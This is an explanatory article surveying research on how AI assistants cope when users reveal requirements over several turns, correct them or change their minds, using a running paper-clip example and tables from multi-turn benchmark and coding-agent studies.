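With the trained model, people answered fewer but longer questions, finished sooner and got images somewhat closer to the photograph. The gain in similarity is measured against the image their first prompt alone would have produced, on a scale with a maximum of 1, so both gains are small.

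Both versions kept asking until the participant stopped them, so the experiment is better evidence about the quality of questions than about how often to ask. The researchers didn't measure annoyance, and a busy manager would probably have less patience than participants who were paid and offered a bonus for good results. The researchers also trained a version on simulated users who might stop answering early, but it did no better with impatient simulated users than the version trained on patient ones.

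Users may also not know the answer. The stationery maker can't say what diameter of wire she needs, just as the junior researchers often lacked the right technical term. The assistant can ask for something she does know, such as how many sheets her customers clip together, and work out the diameter from that.

An assistant can also offer possible meanings so that the user only has to recognise the one she intended. Rosenthal and colleagues match the form of the question to the number of possible meanings. With two or three, the assistant briefly answers each and asks which one the user meant. With about four to eight, it lists them without further explanation, and with many more it asks an open question. The first form may save the user from replying, because the assistant may have already given the answer she needs.

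Some facts are unknown to her but available elsewhere, such as the price of ridged wire. Asking her about the price would waste her time, however uncertain the assistant was. Wen and colleagues want agents to distinguish gaps they can fill by searching from those only the user can fill.

A more basic difficulty is that some preferences form only when a person sees a draft. The stationery maker may have no opinion about the look of a ridged clip until she holds one. The assistance game assumes the person knows θ from the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ change from one round to the next, but still assumes the person observes each new value.

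The rewritten queries that Wen and colleagues collected fit this objection, because people added details after reading a first answer. They may have formed new preferences or only noticed what they had forgotten to say. The image experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants could look at the photograph throughout.

One reply is that an assistant can show the user a draft instead of asking a question. In the Minecraft experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant built the walls of a house too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. Likewise, the stationery maker might need only half a minute to look at a rough sketch of three clips, and she could point to the one she liked. A question about style would take her longer, and she would struggle to answer it.

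This works when a draft takes little effort to make, read and discard. The player could remove a block without leaving a trace, but a draft that the stationery maker rejects stays in the context, where it can affect later replies. And the assistant can't discard a letter once it has sent it to her customers.

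## Requirements that arrive over several turns

Whether an assistant asks questions or shows drafts, it learns the stationery maker's requirements a few at a time. She first asks for better paper clips, then mentions the returned boxes in her second message. Later she adds that a clip has to hold 20 sheets and that her budget is fixed. Her aim is the same throughout. In most experiments, assistants do worse when requirements arrive gradually like this than when they are all given at the start, even though the assistant ends up with the same information.

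### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The best-known of these experiments is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which researchers from Microsoft and Salesforce released in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They took complete instructions from existing tests and cut each one into pieces that a user could send one at a time. In one of the original problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each of the others adds one fact.

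A language model split each instruction into pieces and reworded them as chat messages. Apart from the first, the pieces had to make sense in any order. To check that nothing important was missing, the researchers gave a model all the pieces in a single message, repeated this ten times, and dropped any instruction whose average score fell below 80% of the score for the original wording. They then read and edited every set by hand.

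GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. For example, if the assistant asked how fast Jay works, the simulated user could reveal that next. Another program checked each reply for an attempt at the full answer and scored any it found. The conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or no pieces remained.

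The piecemeal format had an advantage because only the best attempt counted. An assistant that received the instruction in five pieces could make five attempts, compared with one at the original instruction. On the other hand, the researchers never told the assistant that the first message would be incomplete, because they wanted to see what it did by default.

The study tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks with 90 to 120 instructions each. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each of three formats: the original instruction, the instruction split into pieces but sent in one message, and the same pieces sent one per turn. This produced more than 200,000 conversations.

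### Average, aptitude and unreliability

Every attempt gets a score from 0 to 100. If S₁ to S_N are a model's scores on N attempts at one instruction, the researchers calculate

- average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly what the model achieves when an attempt goes well. Unreliability is the distance between a good attempt and a bad one.

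Suppose two assistants each write the stationery maker's letter to her customers ten times, and someone scores the letters.

| Assistant | Ten scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60 every time | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Second | 90 six times, 15 four times | 60 | 90 | 75 |

The two assistants have the same average, but the first can't write a better letter, while the second can but often doesn't. The stationery maker will ask for only one letter, so with the second assistant she has a 40% chance of getting a bad one.

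### How much the models lost

All 15 models did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4.1, then one of the strongest models, had fairly typical results.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Write commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
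| Solve a school mathematics problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describe a table in a caption | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise a set of documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The introduction to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* says scores fell by an average of 25 points, from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative loss of 28%. The abstract gives an average loss of 39%. The detailed results support the larger figure, since models kept about 61% of their original score on average across the tasks.

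When all the pieces of an instruction were in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score. Dividing and rewording the instructions therefore lowered scores only slightly, and nearly all of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On a typical instruction, a good attempt now scored about 50 points more than a bad one. The stronger models had been more reliable when given complete instructions, but this advantage almost disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 to 50, while Llama 3.1 8B's, which was already high, rose from 49 to 56.

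Models choose their words partly at random, and developers can reduce this randomness. Doing so cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8. In piecemeal conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 even at the lowest setting for both the assistant and the simulated user. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

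To see how many turns it takes to make a model less reliable, the researchers took 31 instructions, each with eight pieces, and spread the pieces over one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's was 32, 45 and 56. A single follow-up message was therefore enough to make both models less reliable. But the researchers tested only these two models, and most instructions in the main experiment had fewer pieces, so splitting a simpler request into two messages might do less harm.

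Some tasks don't suffer when they are split over several turns. When the researchers had the same two models translate ten sentences from German, two at a time, neither did worse than when it got the whole text at once. Each new pair was a separate job that left the earlier translations unchanged. By contrast, learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer, just as the 20-sheet requirement changes the whole design of a clip. The stationery maker could safely wait until later to ask for the label on the box to be in German.

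### Four possible causes

The researchers then compared conversations that went well with conversations that went badly and identified four habits that seemed to do harm.

Models often answer too early. In the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess whatever the user hasn't mentioned yet, and those guesses may conflict with what the user says later. Part of the difference may come from the method, though. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, so a correct first attempt is always in the last turn and would count as late however early it came.

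Models also tend to patch their earlier wrong answers instead of starting again, and the answers get longer. By the last attempt, they were between 20% and 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, depending on the task. Even programs that worked averaged 850 characters in piecemeal conversations, 27% more than the 668 characters they averaged with the complete instruction.

A patch can break something that used to work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn programming conversations with accumulating requirements. Depending on the model, programs lost previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of tasks. The losses were concentrated in turns that added requirements for error handling or for accepting more kinds of input, and later turns rarely restored the lost behaviour. Similarly, if the stationery maker's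 assistant has designed a clip that doesn't tear paper, a revised version might tear it after she adds that the clip must hold 20 sheets.

The third habit is neglecting the middle turns. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn, so the citations show which turns a model had drawn on. In summaries written after eight turns, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. Stronger models neglected the middle turns less.

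Finally, longer replies were associated with worse results. The researchers compared conversations in which the same model worked on the same instruction. In five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored highest or nearly highest. In programming, the fifth of conversations with the shortest replies averaged 55.3, and the fifth with the longest averaged 42.5. The exception was writing commands for other software, where the conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest. The researchers suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with things the user said. That would also explain why o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the other models, since their replies were a third longer on average.

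These are comparisons after the fact, so they can't show that the habits cause the failures. A model may ramble because it is already confused.

### Failure of skill or misunderstanding?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the same losses to a communication breakdown between user and model. They argue that answering early is not simply an error, because developers train models to be helpful and people seldom like an assistant that keeps refusing to answer or asking for more details. A model that lacks information therefore guesses what a typical user would want and offers a provisional answer. The assistant that shows the stationery maker a draft instead of asking her about style does much the same.

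If the draft proposes cheaper wire and the user replies only "it has to hold 20 sheets", the assistant may take her silence about the wire as approval, although she meant that the draft was wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated users in these tests are especially misleading in this way, because they add the next fact without objecting to a wrong answer.

They express the argument as a formula:

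P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | aim) × P(aim | conversation)

where the sum runs over all the aims the user might have. The first factor is how well the model carries out an aim it knows, and the second is how well it infers the aim from the conversation. Suppose the assistant would produce a good design 95% of the time if it knew the stationery maker's aim, but infers that aim correctly only half the time. If a wrong aim never leads to a good design, it succeeds in about 48% of cases, although there is nothing wrong with its engineering.

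In their own tests, Liu and colleagues put the pieces into a natural order, in case a jumbled order had caused the earlier losses. GPT-5.2 still fell from over 90% to 48.5% on four tasks with one right answer. They also gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves the relevant ones. Its average rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%, which is fairly good evidence that forgetting is not the main problem. A separate program that rewrites the user's messages as one clear request helped much more, as a later section describes.

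Liu and colleagues claim that larger models and better training can't solve the problem by themselves, because the missing information is not in the conversation. That is true in the second turn, but not in the last, when the user has supplied every piece. Models that received the same pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their score. Liu and colleagues also cite a relative loss of about 60% across models of all sizes in the earlier experiment, but this seems to be a misreading, since the models kept roughly 60% of their score, with a range of 50.5% to 66.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) has since reported recovering 75–100% of the lost performance through training.

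Their more modest claim holds up better. A model can have all the facts in its context and still misjudge how a new message bears on its earlier draft. This is compatible with the four habits and gives a reason for the second. Both accounts also imply that the model's earlier replies cause many of the errors, either because the model copies from them or because it treats them as accepted by the user.

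### The model's own earlier words

Li and colleagues tested this directly by giving models the same 627 instructions in pieces. Replacing a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The five models scored between 0.137 and 0.224 lower with piecemeal instructions than with complete ones, or 0.186 lower on average. Replacing their earlier replies with identical acknowledgements recovered only about a seventh of that loss. The replies could account for a larger share, because the acknowledgements may have hurt the final answer in some other way, for instance by encouraging a very short reply.

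The average also combines helpful and harmful effects. For tasks with right or wrong answers, Li and colleagues compared 1,924 conversations before and after the change.

| Before the replacement | Conversations | Changed result afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong final answer | 595 | 303 became right (50.9%) |
| Right final answer | 1,329 | 195 became wrong (14.7%) |

Removing the models' earlier replies raised the overall share of right answers from 69% to 75%. It helped most when the task was to write commands for other software (+0.223), but it made programming results worse (−0.133), perhaps because a half-finished program is often worth building on. DeepSeek V3.2 did considerably worse without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better.

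When the researchers replaced only one reply at a time, 31.5% of the replacements improved the result and 10.8% made it worse. A reply's position and its distance from the end were poor predictors of whether it mattered. Some of these changes must be luck, since each conversation had about six replies to replace and so about six chances to improve. The researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, and 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

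Huang and colleagues, who reported the chart-drawing bug described earlier, also found that accuracy on piecemeal mathematics problems can fall when a model's past replies stay in the context. But this harm comes from particular replies and doesn't account for most of the loss. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, most of the loss remained even though the model had no earlier draft to copy from or to mistakenly believe the user had approved. This counts against both explanations. Models may instead give too much weight to the latest message, which would fit the neglect of middle turns, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

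### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all 15 models in the original experiment. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), two of whom had also worked on the original study, tested more recent models in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They mostly examined conversations in which the user changes her requirements or moves to another task, which are covered in the next section. But they also tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in conversations where the aim stays fixed and the user gives part of the request first, then the rest in two more messages.

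| Task | Instructions | GPT-5.1, complete | GPT-5.1, in pieces | GPT-5.5, complete | GPT-5.5, in pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 200 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 96 |
| Database queries | 100 | 72 | 72 | 80 | 76 |
| Searching for hard-to-find facts | 100 | 49 | 45 | 65 | 46 |
| Repairing software | 50 | 72 | 50 | 86 | 80 |

(All scores are percentages of right answers.)

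Most of GPT-5.5's losses are small. Six points on 50 software tasks is a difference of three tasks, which could easily be chance. The drop from 65 to 46 in search is much larger, and it left GPT-5.5 no better than GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.5 scored 57 on the same questions in longer conversations that also included changed requirements and task switches, which should have been harder, so the 46 may be partly due to chance.

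Newer models can still do much worse on mathematics when requirements arrive over several turns. Liu and colleagues used problems from the same collection as Tack and colleagues, and GPT-5.2, which is from the same model family, fell from 94.5% to 69.6%. The two results probably differ more because of the conversations than because of the models. Tack and colleagues used only three turns, and their scripted user introduced each new fact with a phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which signals that the earlier request was incomplete. The simulated user in the original design often gave no such signal. Li and colleagues, who also used the original instructions, found that GPT-5.6 Luna still scored 0.137 lower when the instructions came in pieces.

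Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of the mathematics conversations to state what the user currently wanted. It was right in 99% of cases after the user had added one fact and 98% after two. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models misunderstand the user, because GPT-5.1 had lost hardly any accuracy on these problems, so there was little misunderstanding to find. The same check on the search or software tasks would be more informative.

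Search adds a difficulty, because the assistant has to decide what to look up after each message. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave ten models 750 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and ran 1.5 million conversations with and without various search programs. Answers lost 11.7% of their quality when the assistant searched with everything the user had written so far, and 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. If a user asking about paper clips adds "and the budget is fixed", a search for those words alone would find very little about paper clips.

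Some of that loss came from rewording the questions, before the researchers had spread them over several turns, because search programs are sensitive to phrasing. In other cases, the search found the right documents but the model didn't put the facts together. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation. Handa and Azad also found that unreliability rose by 47%, a smaller increase than in the original experiment.

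### Simulated users and single right answers

A program played the user in all of these experiments except Huang and colleagues' study of real chats. The simulators made few outright mistakes. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that its researchers inspected a sample of their conversations and judged about 98% to be valid. But a simulated user that works correctly can still behave differently from a real one.

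Those researchers think their figures underestimate the losses in ordinary use. Their simulated user always has a clear goal, states it in the first message, and has given all the details by the end. Real people misunderstand technical terms, forget things and give up, so the stationery maker might never mention that the clips mustn't tear paper.

There are also reasons to expect smaller losses in real conversations. Many don't have this structure. In the chat logs that Huang and colleagues examined, 36.4% of the user's messages could be answered without any of the earlier ones. A person who sees a bad draft can also object to it, which the simulated user rarely did. If the assistant proposed a second shift, the stationery maker would be unlikely to reply with only the size of her budget. It is therefore unclear whether the simulations overstate or understate the losses, and they are better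 evidence that the problem exists than of how often it affects people.

Another limitation is that most of the tasks have one right answer and the others have a fixed scoring method. This makes the results easy to check, but the researchers did not test open-ended work such as creative writing. Several different clips might satisfy the stationery maker, so an early guess about the wire need not ruin the final design. But she has no equivalent of the tests that catch a wrong program, so a plan that still contains the assistant's guess about cheaper wire may look reasonable to her until the boxes come back.

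## Corrections and changes of mind

So far, each message from the stationery maker has added to her request, but she can also object to the work or change what she wants. Suppose the assistant has proposed the thicker-wire clip, which holds 30 sheets and costs 55 cents a box, and she replies, "Forget the grip, look at the price."

This may be a correction, meaning that the work doesn't match her aim, which hasn't changed. If so, she still wants the cheapest clip that holds 20 sheets, and the assistant has added more grip than the clip needs. The right answer is then the ridged wire, which holds 22 sheets for 46 cents.

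It may instead be a revision, meaning she has changed the aim or one of its requirements. Perhaps a chain of discount shops has offered to buy all the clips she can make for under 35 cents a box, and its customers rarely clip more than five sheets. The 20-sheet requirement then no longer applies, and the right answer is the thinner wire, which makes clips that hold 10 sheets and cost 32 cents a box.

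If the assistant mistakes a correction for a revision, the user gets a clip that grips worse than the one her customers are already returning. The opposite mistake gives her a clip that costs 11 cents more than the shops will pay. Neither mistake is obvious at first, because both clips are cheaper than the one she objected to.

Corrections and revisions also affect earlier work differently. After a correction, the assistant should check whether the same misreading has affected anything else, such as a test plan that also demands 30 sheets. Work done before a revision was right at the time, but some of it may now be out of date. For example, the assistant would have to discard a draft advertisement that promises a firmer grip.

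The assistant can often tell from the rest of the conversation which she means. If she has already complained twice about the cost, she is probably correcting the assistant, and if she has just mentioned the discount shops, she has probably changed her mind. If the assistant can't tell, it can ask "Does it still have to hold 20 sheets?", which she can answer quickly.

### Revealing, revising and switching

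Tack and colleagues, whose results for requests revealed in pieces appeared in the previous section, also tested what happens when the request itself changes. They describe the user's intent at turn t as

I_t = (f_t, C_t, C_t^rev, y_t)

where f is the task, C is the set of details that define it, C^rev contains the details the user has mentioned so far, and y is the right answer. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York reveals a detail when she adds that she is vegan. She revises a detail when she changes New York to Brooklyn, and she switches task when she asks the assistant to book a table. After a switch, some of the old details still apply.

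The researchers built each conversation from a problem with a known answer. They put the original problem at the end so that they could mark the final answer in the usual way. To create a revision, a language model replaced one value in the problem with a wrong one, which the simulated user gives first and corrects later. To create a switch, the model wrote an earlier task that leads naturally to the original one. For example, one original problem was to name an ancient village near Santa Fe, and the earlier task was to find the length of the walking trail there.

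In the main experiment, each kind of change happened twice, for six changes per conversation. The table compares the percentage of right answers when the model got the final request at once with the percentage after the six changes.

| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
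| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

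In mathematics, every model lost between 16 and 22 points, even though the models almost never get these problems wrong when given the whole question at once.

The software results range from no loss to complete failure. Each agent could make 100 tool calls per user message, and some, including GPT-5.1, used them all. Nearly all of these calls searched or read code, and fewer than four in 100 ran or edited anything. The researchers had doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 because they reached it more readily, and DeepSeek then lost nothing. The zeros therefore partly reflect the limit, and this column is a poor guide to which model best follows a changing request. Still, an agent that reads code until it reaches the limit leaves the user without a repair.

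### Why switching task is hardest

The researchers also tested each kind of change separately. These are GPT-5.5's results:

| Changes in the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each kind | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

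Two revisions did little harm, but they were easy to follow because the user replaced one value with another of the same type and announced the change with words like "Wait, I need to correct that." In one conversation, she explains that she had swapped two numbers, so neither her aim nor the assistant's work was at fault. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can tell a correction from a revision. "Forget the grip, look at the price" is harder to follow, since it gives no new value and no reason.

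Two switches lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 12 points in mathematics and 15 in database queries, but by only a few points in search and software. Tack and colleagues suggest that a switch requires the model to set aside more of what it has read. But it can't ignore the old task entirely, because some details still apply. If the stationery maker stops discussing the design and asks for a letter to her wire supplier, the letter should keep to her budget but leave out the colour of the box.

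On the mathematics problems, four models did fairly well when they had to answer immediately after a switch, but substantially worse when the user revealed or revised something between the switch and their answer. They seem to have trouble combining details from before the switch with details from after it.

Conversation length doesn't explain the losses. GPT-5.1 got 87% of the mathematics problems right in conversations of four user messages, with one change of each kind. When the researchers added three messages that repeated earlier ones, it got 87.5%. When they used the three extra messages for further changes instead, it got 82%.

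As the previous section reported, GPT-5.1 could nearly always state what the user wanted after she revealed new details. It did almost as well after revisions (98% right after one and 96% after two), but worse after switches (89% after one and 82% after two). Its accuracy on the problems themselves was 87% after two switches, close enough to 82% to suggest that many of its wrong answers were answers to the wrong question. Longer reasoning made no difference. After all six changes, the model was right 82% of the time with it and 83% without it.

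Misreading the question can't fully explain the lower scores on database queries. When the researchers restated the full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score after two switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved without the earlier conversation.

### Requirements the user has withdrawn

A user can also drop a requirement without replacing it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes such withdrawals in IntentFlux, a set of tests that treats a request as a list of requirements the user can add, delete or replace. The simulated user sometimes gives a value that she later replaces, and sometimes adds a requirement that she later withdraws. The researchers kept an added requirement only if following it would change the score, so that an assistant that still followed it after she withdrew it would lose points.

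They tested eight models on 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries, tool use, summaries and descriptions of tables. When the models received the final request at once, they earned full marks on 58% to 64% of the tasks. This fell to 29% to 45% in conversations with few changes, and to 18% to 26% in those with many. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, fell from 59% to 34% and then to 18%. The starting figures look low mainly because summaries and table descriptions, which make up 42 of the 125 tasks, almost never earn full marks. This leaves a practical maximum of about 66%.

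"Many" changes here means only a few. In a larger set of 627 tasks that the researchers built in the same way, the hardest conversations averaged about two replaced values and two or three withdrawn requirements. They also ran to 37 turns, compared with 13 for the easiest.

To separate the two effects, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message and then filled the conversation with confirmations that nothing had changed. Its average score was 0.734 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.778 it achieved with no conversation. When the request changed during equally long conversations, it scored 0.469. In mathematics, however, it scored 0.667 with or without changes, compared with 0.952 for a single message, so the extra turns alone could account for the loss. This comparison used only 21 problems.

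The effect was smaller for agents acting in a simulated service, such as food delivery or travel booking. Qwen's average score fell from 0.697 to 0.594, but it still completed 19% of tasks perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to old requirements that keep affecting the answer, but their own reading of the transcripts only partly supports this. After a deletion, the final answer often correctly left out the deleted requirement. When a value changed in a tool-use task, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place, as if the stationery maker had changed her price limit to 35 cents and the assistant had designed a clip for 35 sheets. The scores show that changes of mind lead to worse answers, but not how many of the errors came from an obsolete requirement.

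A dropped requirement can also keep affecting the work through decisions that depended on it. Suppose the assistant chose a slow bending speed to improve the grip, and the stationery maker then drops the grip requirement. The slow speed may stay in the production plan because nothing in the plan contradicts it, although she no longer has a reason to pay for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a summary of the conversation can preserve such a decision for the same reason.

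In another comparison, they gave Qwen the exact final requirements just before it answered, with the whole conversation still in its context. Its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, but it remained well below the 0.778 for the same request on its own. Tack and colleagues found the same pattern with database queries. Knowing what the user currently wants therefore isn't always enough, since the old material can still interfere. (Qwen's score before this help was 0.469 in the comparison of conversation lengths and 0.367 here, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

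These losses are far larger than the two or three points that GPT-5.5 usually lost to a pair of revisions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the simulated users also revealed their requirements gradually and withdrew some altogether, and the models were different. The harder IntentFlux conversations contain both more replaced values and more withdrawn requirements, so the results can't show which does more harm.

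### How often people push back

In all of these conversations, a program determined when the user would change her mind. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects real programmers' conversations with coding agents. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The programmers had installed a tool that saves these conversations alongside the resulting code.

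In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. The researchers divide pushback into three kinds:

- a correction redirects the agent or supplies something it missed ("you changed the wrong file")
- a rejection refuses or undoes the work ("put it back the way it was")
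- a failure report tells the agent that the result doesn't work ("I get a 404 now")

Their category of corrections is wider than the one used here because it includes revisions such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The 45.7% therefore includes some cases where the agent had done what the user wanted at the time.

The researchers also classified the user's behaviour over each whole session, and these labels come closer to the distinction. An "expert nitpicker" keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent carries it out, while a "mind changer" changes the goal. One mind changer first wanted to hide a command from a program's users and then decided to remove it entirely. Nitpickers were the most common type. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code, and 8% of the others.

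This suggests that programmers correct their agents much more often than they change their goals. But each session got only one label, for its dominant pattern, so someone who mostly nitpicked but changed her mind once would still count as a nitpicker. People who know less about the work may also change their minds more often.

The exact percentages are also uncertain because language models assigned the labels. On 100 messages that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on which kind it was. For the types of user, the agreement was 69%.

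Some of the recorded sessions show why people interrupt. One user asked an agent to update a README file, the page that introduces a software project, but the agent started installing software. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. In another session, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation, even after the user corrected it. These corrections failed because the agent didn't act on them properly, so clearer messages might not have helped.

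People also often interrupted just as the agent finished a plan and was about to carry it out. This step made up 0.1% of all agent actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Objecting then is sensible because changing a plan takes less work than undoing the result. Likewise, the stationery maker would do better to say "forget the grip" before the workshop bends the samples.

### What the back-and-forth costs

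The recordings can't show how an agent would have done if it had received the whole request at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of 75 demanding programming tasks. In one version, the agent got the complete instructions at the start. In the other, a simulated user modelled on the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat started with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and then added requirements and objections. Both versions had the same final task and tests.

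| Model | Solved, full instructions | Solved, simulated user | Steps per attempt | Cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 27% | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 25% | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 17% | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 19% | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks with the simulated user as with full instructions, and each attempt cost two to four times as much. The cost per solved task therefore rose from about $10 to $44 for Opus 4.8 and from about $6 to $40 for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude the user's time. A fifth model, Kimi K2.6, usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could mention the remaining requirements.

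The number of messages doesn't seem to be the main problem. With a more cooperative simulated user, who gave more information at once and exchanged fewer than four messages with the agent on average, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29% of the tasks, only slightly more than with the nitpicker.

Both models also learned most of what the user wanted. Another model judged that their final code addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, though only about a quarter of the attempts passed the tests. GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed attempts. About a third of the labels were for programming mistakes, and another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never carried out. A further 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, so the low scores are partly due to the test itself.

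Better agents need fewer corrections. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, many of them from SWE-chat. Their simulated user has the aims of the original one and speaks up only when the new agent's work calls for it. Unlike SWE-chat, their scoring separates corrections from new requests:

user correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

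A nudge is a message that only hints at a problem, such as a question that expresses doubt. If the stationery maker wrote "that's the wrong wire" once and "are you sure about the price?" twice, the score would be 1.4.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks and had an average correction score of 1.38. MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of the seven models, solved 40% and had a score of 2.17. Across the seven, models that solved more tasks tended to need less correction, with a correlation of −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

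A weaker agent makes more mistakes, which lead both to more corrections and to fewer solved tasks, so the correlation between them doesn't mean that correcting an agent makes it fail. The gap between the best and the worst model is less than one explicit correction per task, and even the best agent needed more than one correction on a typical task.

Both experiments depend on how well the simulated user imitates a real one. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested this in *SWE-WhatIf* by replaying 89 recorded sessions with two versions of an agent, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. If a simulated user reacts as the real one would, the second agent should win more often. With the simulators from SWE-INTERACT and SWE-Together, it won 51% and 56% of the comparisons, which is too close to chance to count as a difference. With the researchers' own simulator,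 it won 66%.

Kim and colleagues also found that the SWE-Together simulator had no suitable message when the new agent did something the original hadn't. In 96% of replays, it accepted the work or told the agent to carry on at least once. The correction scores in SWE-Together are therefore probably too low, especially for agents with unusual approaches. In 70% of replays, the SWE-INTERACT simulator asked for extra work that the real user had never wanted. Kim and colleagues' own simulator did the same in 52%.

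Kim and colleagues represent changes of mind more directly than the other two experiments. Their simulated user can drop a request when a new fact makes it pointless, as the real user did in the recording, and can give up on one when the agent stops making progress. Each agent's score is the share of goals it met, multiplied by

(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

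where neither count includes the opening request. An agent that met 80% of the goals but needed seven further messages, when the original user had sent three, would score 40%. When the researchers ranked five recent models in this way on 58 tasks, the order depended on how the users worked. The model that did best with people who gave the details at the start was not always the best with people who raised requests as the work went on. With so few tasks, the exact order matters less than the warning that a single ranking may not suit every user.

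### What the recordings leave out

SWE-chat contains only sessions that led to saved code, so a programmer who gave up on the agent and threw everything away would usually leave no record. A language model rated the recorded sessions 73 out of 100 for success on average. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if 10% of all sessions were missing and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 66, and if 30% were missing, 51. They don't know the actual share.

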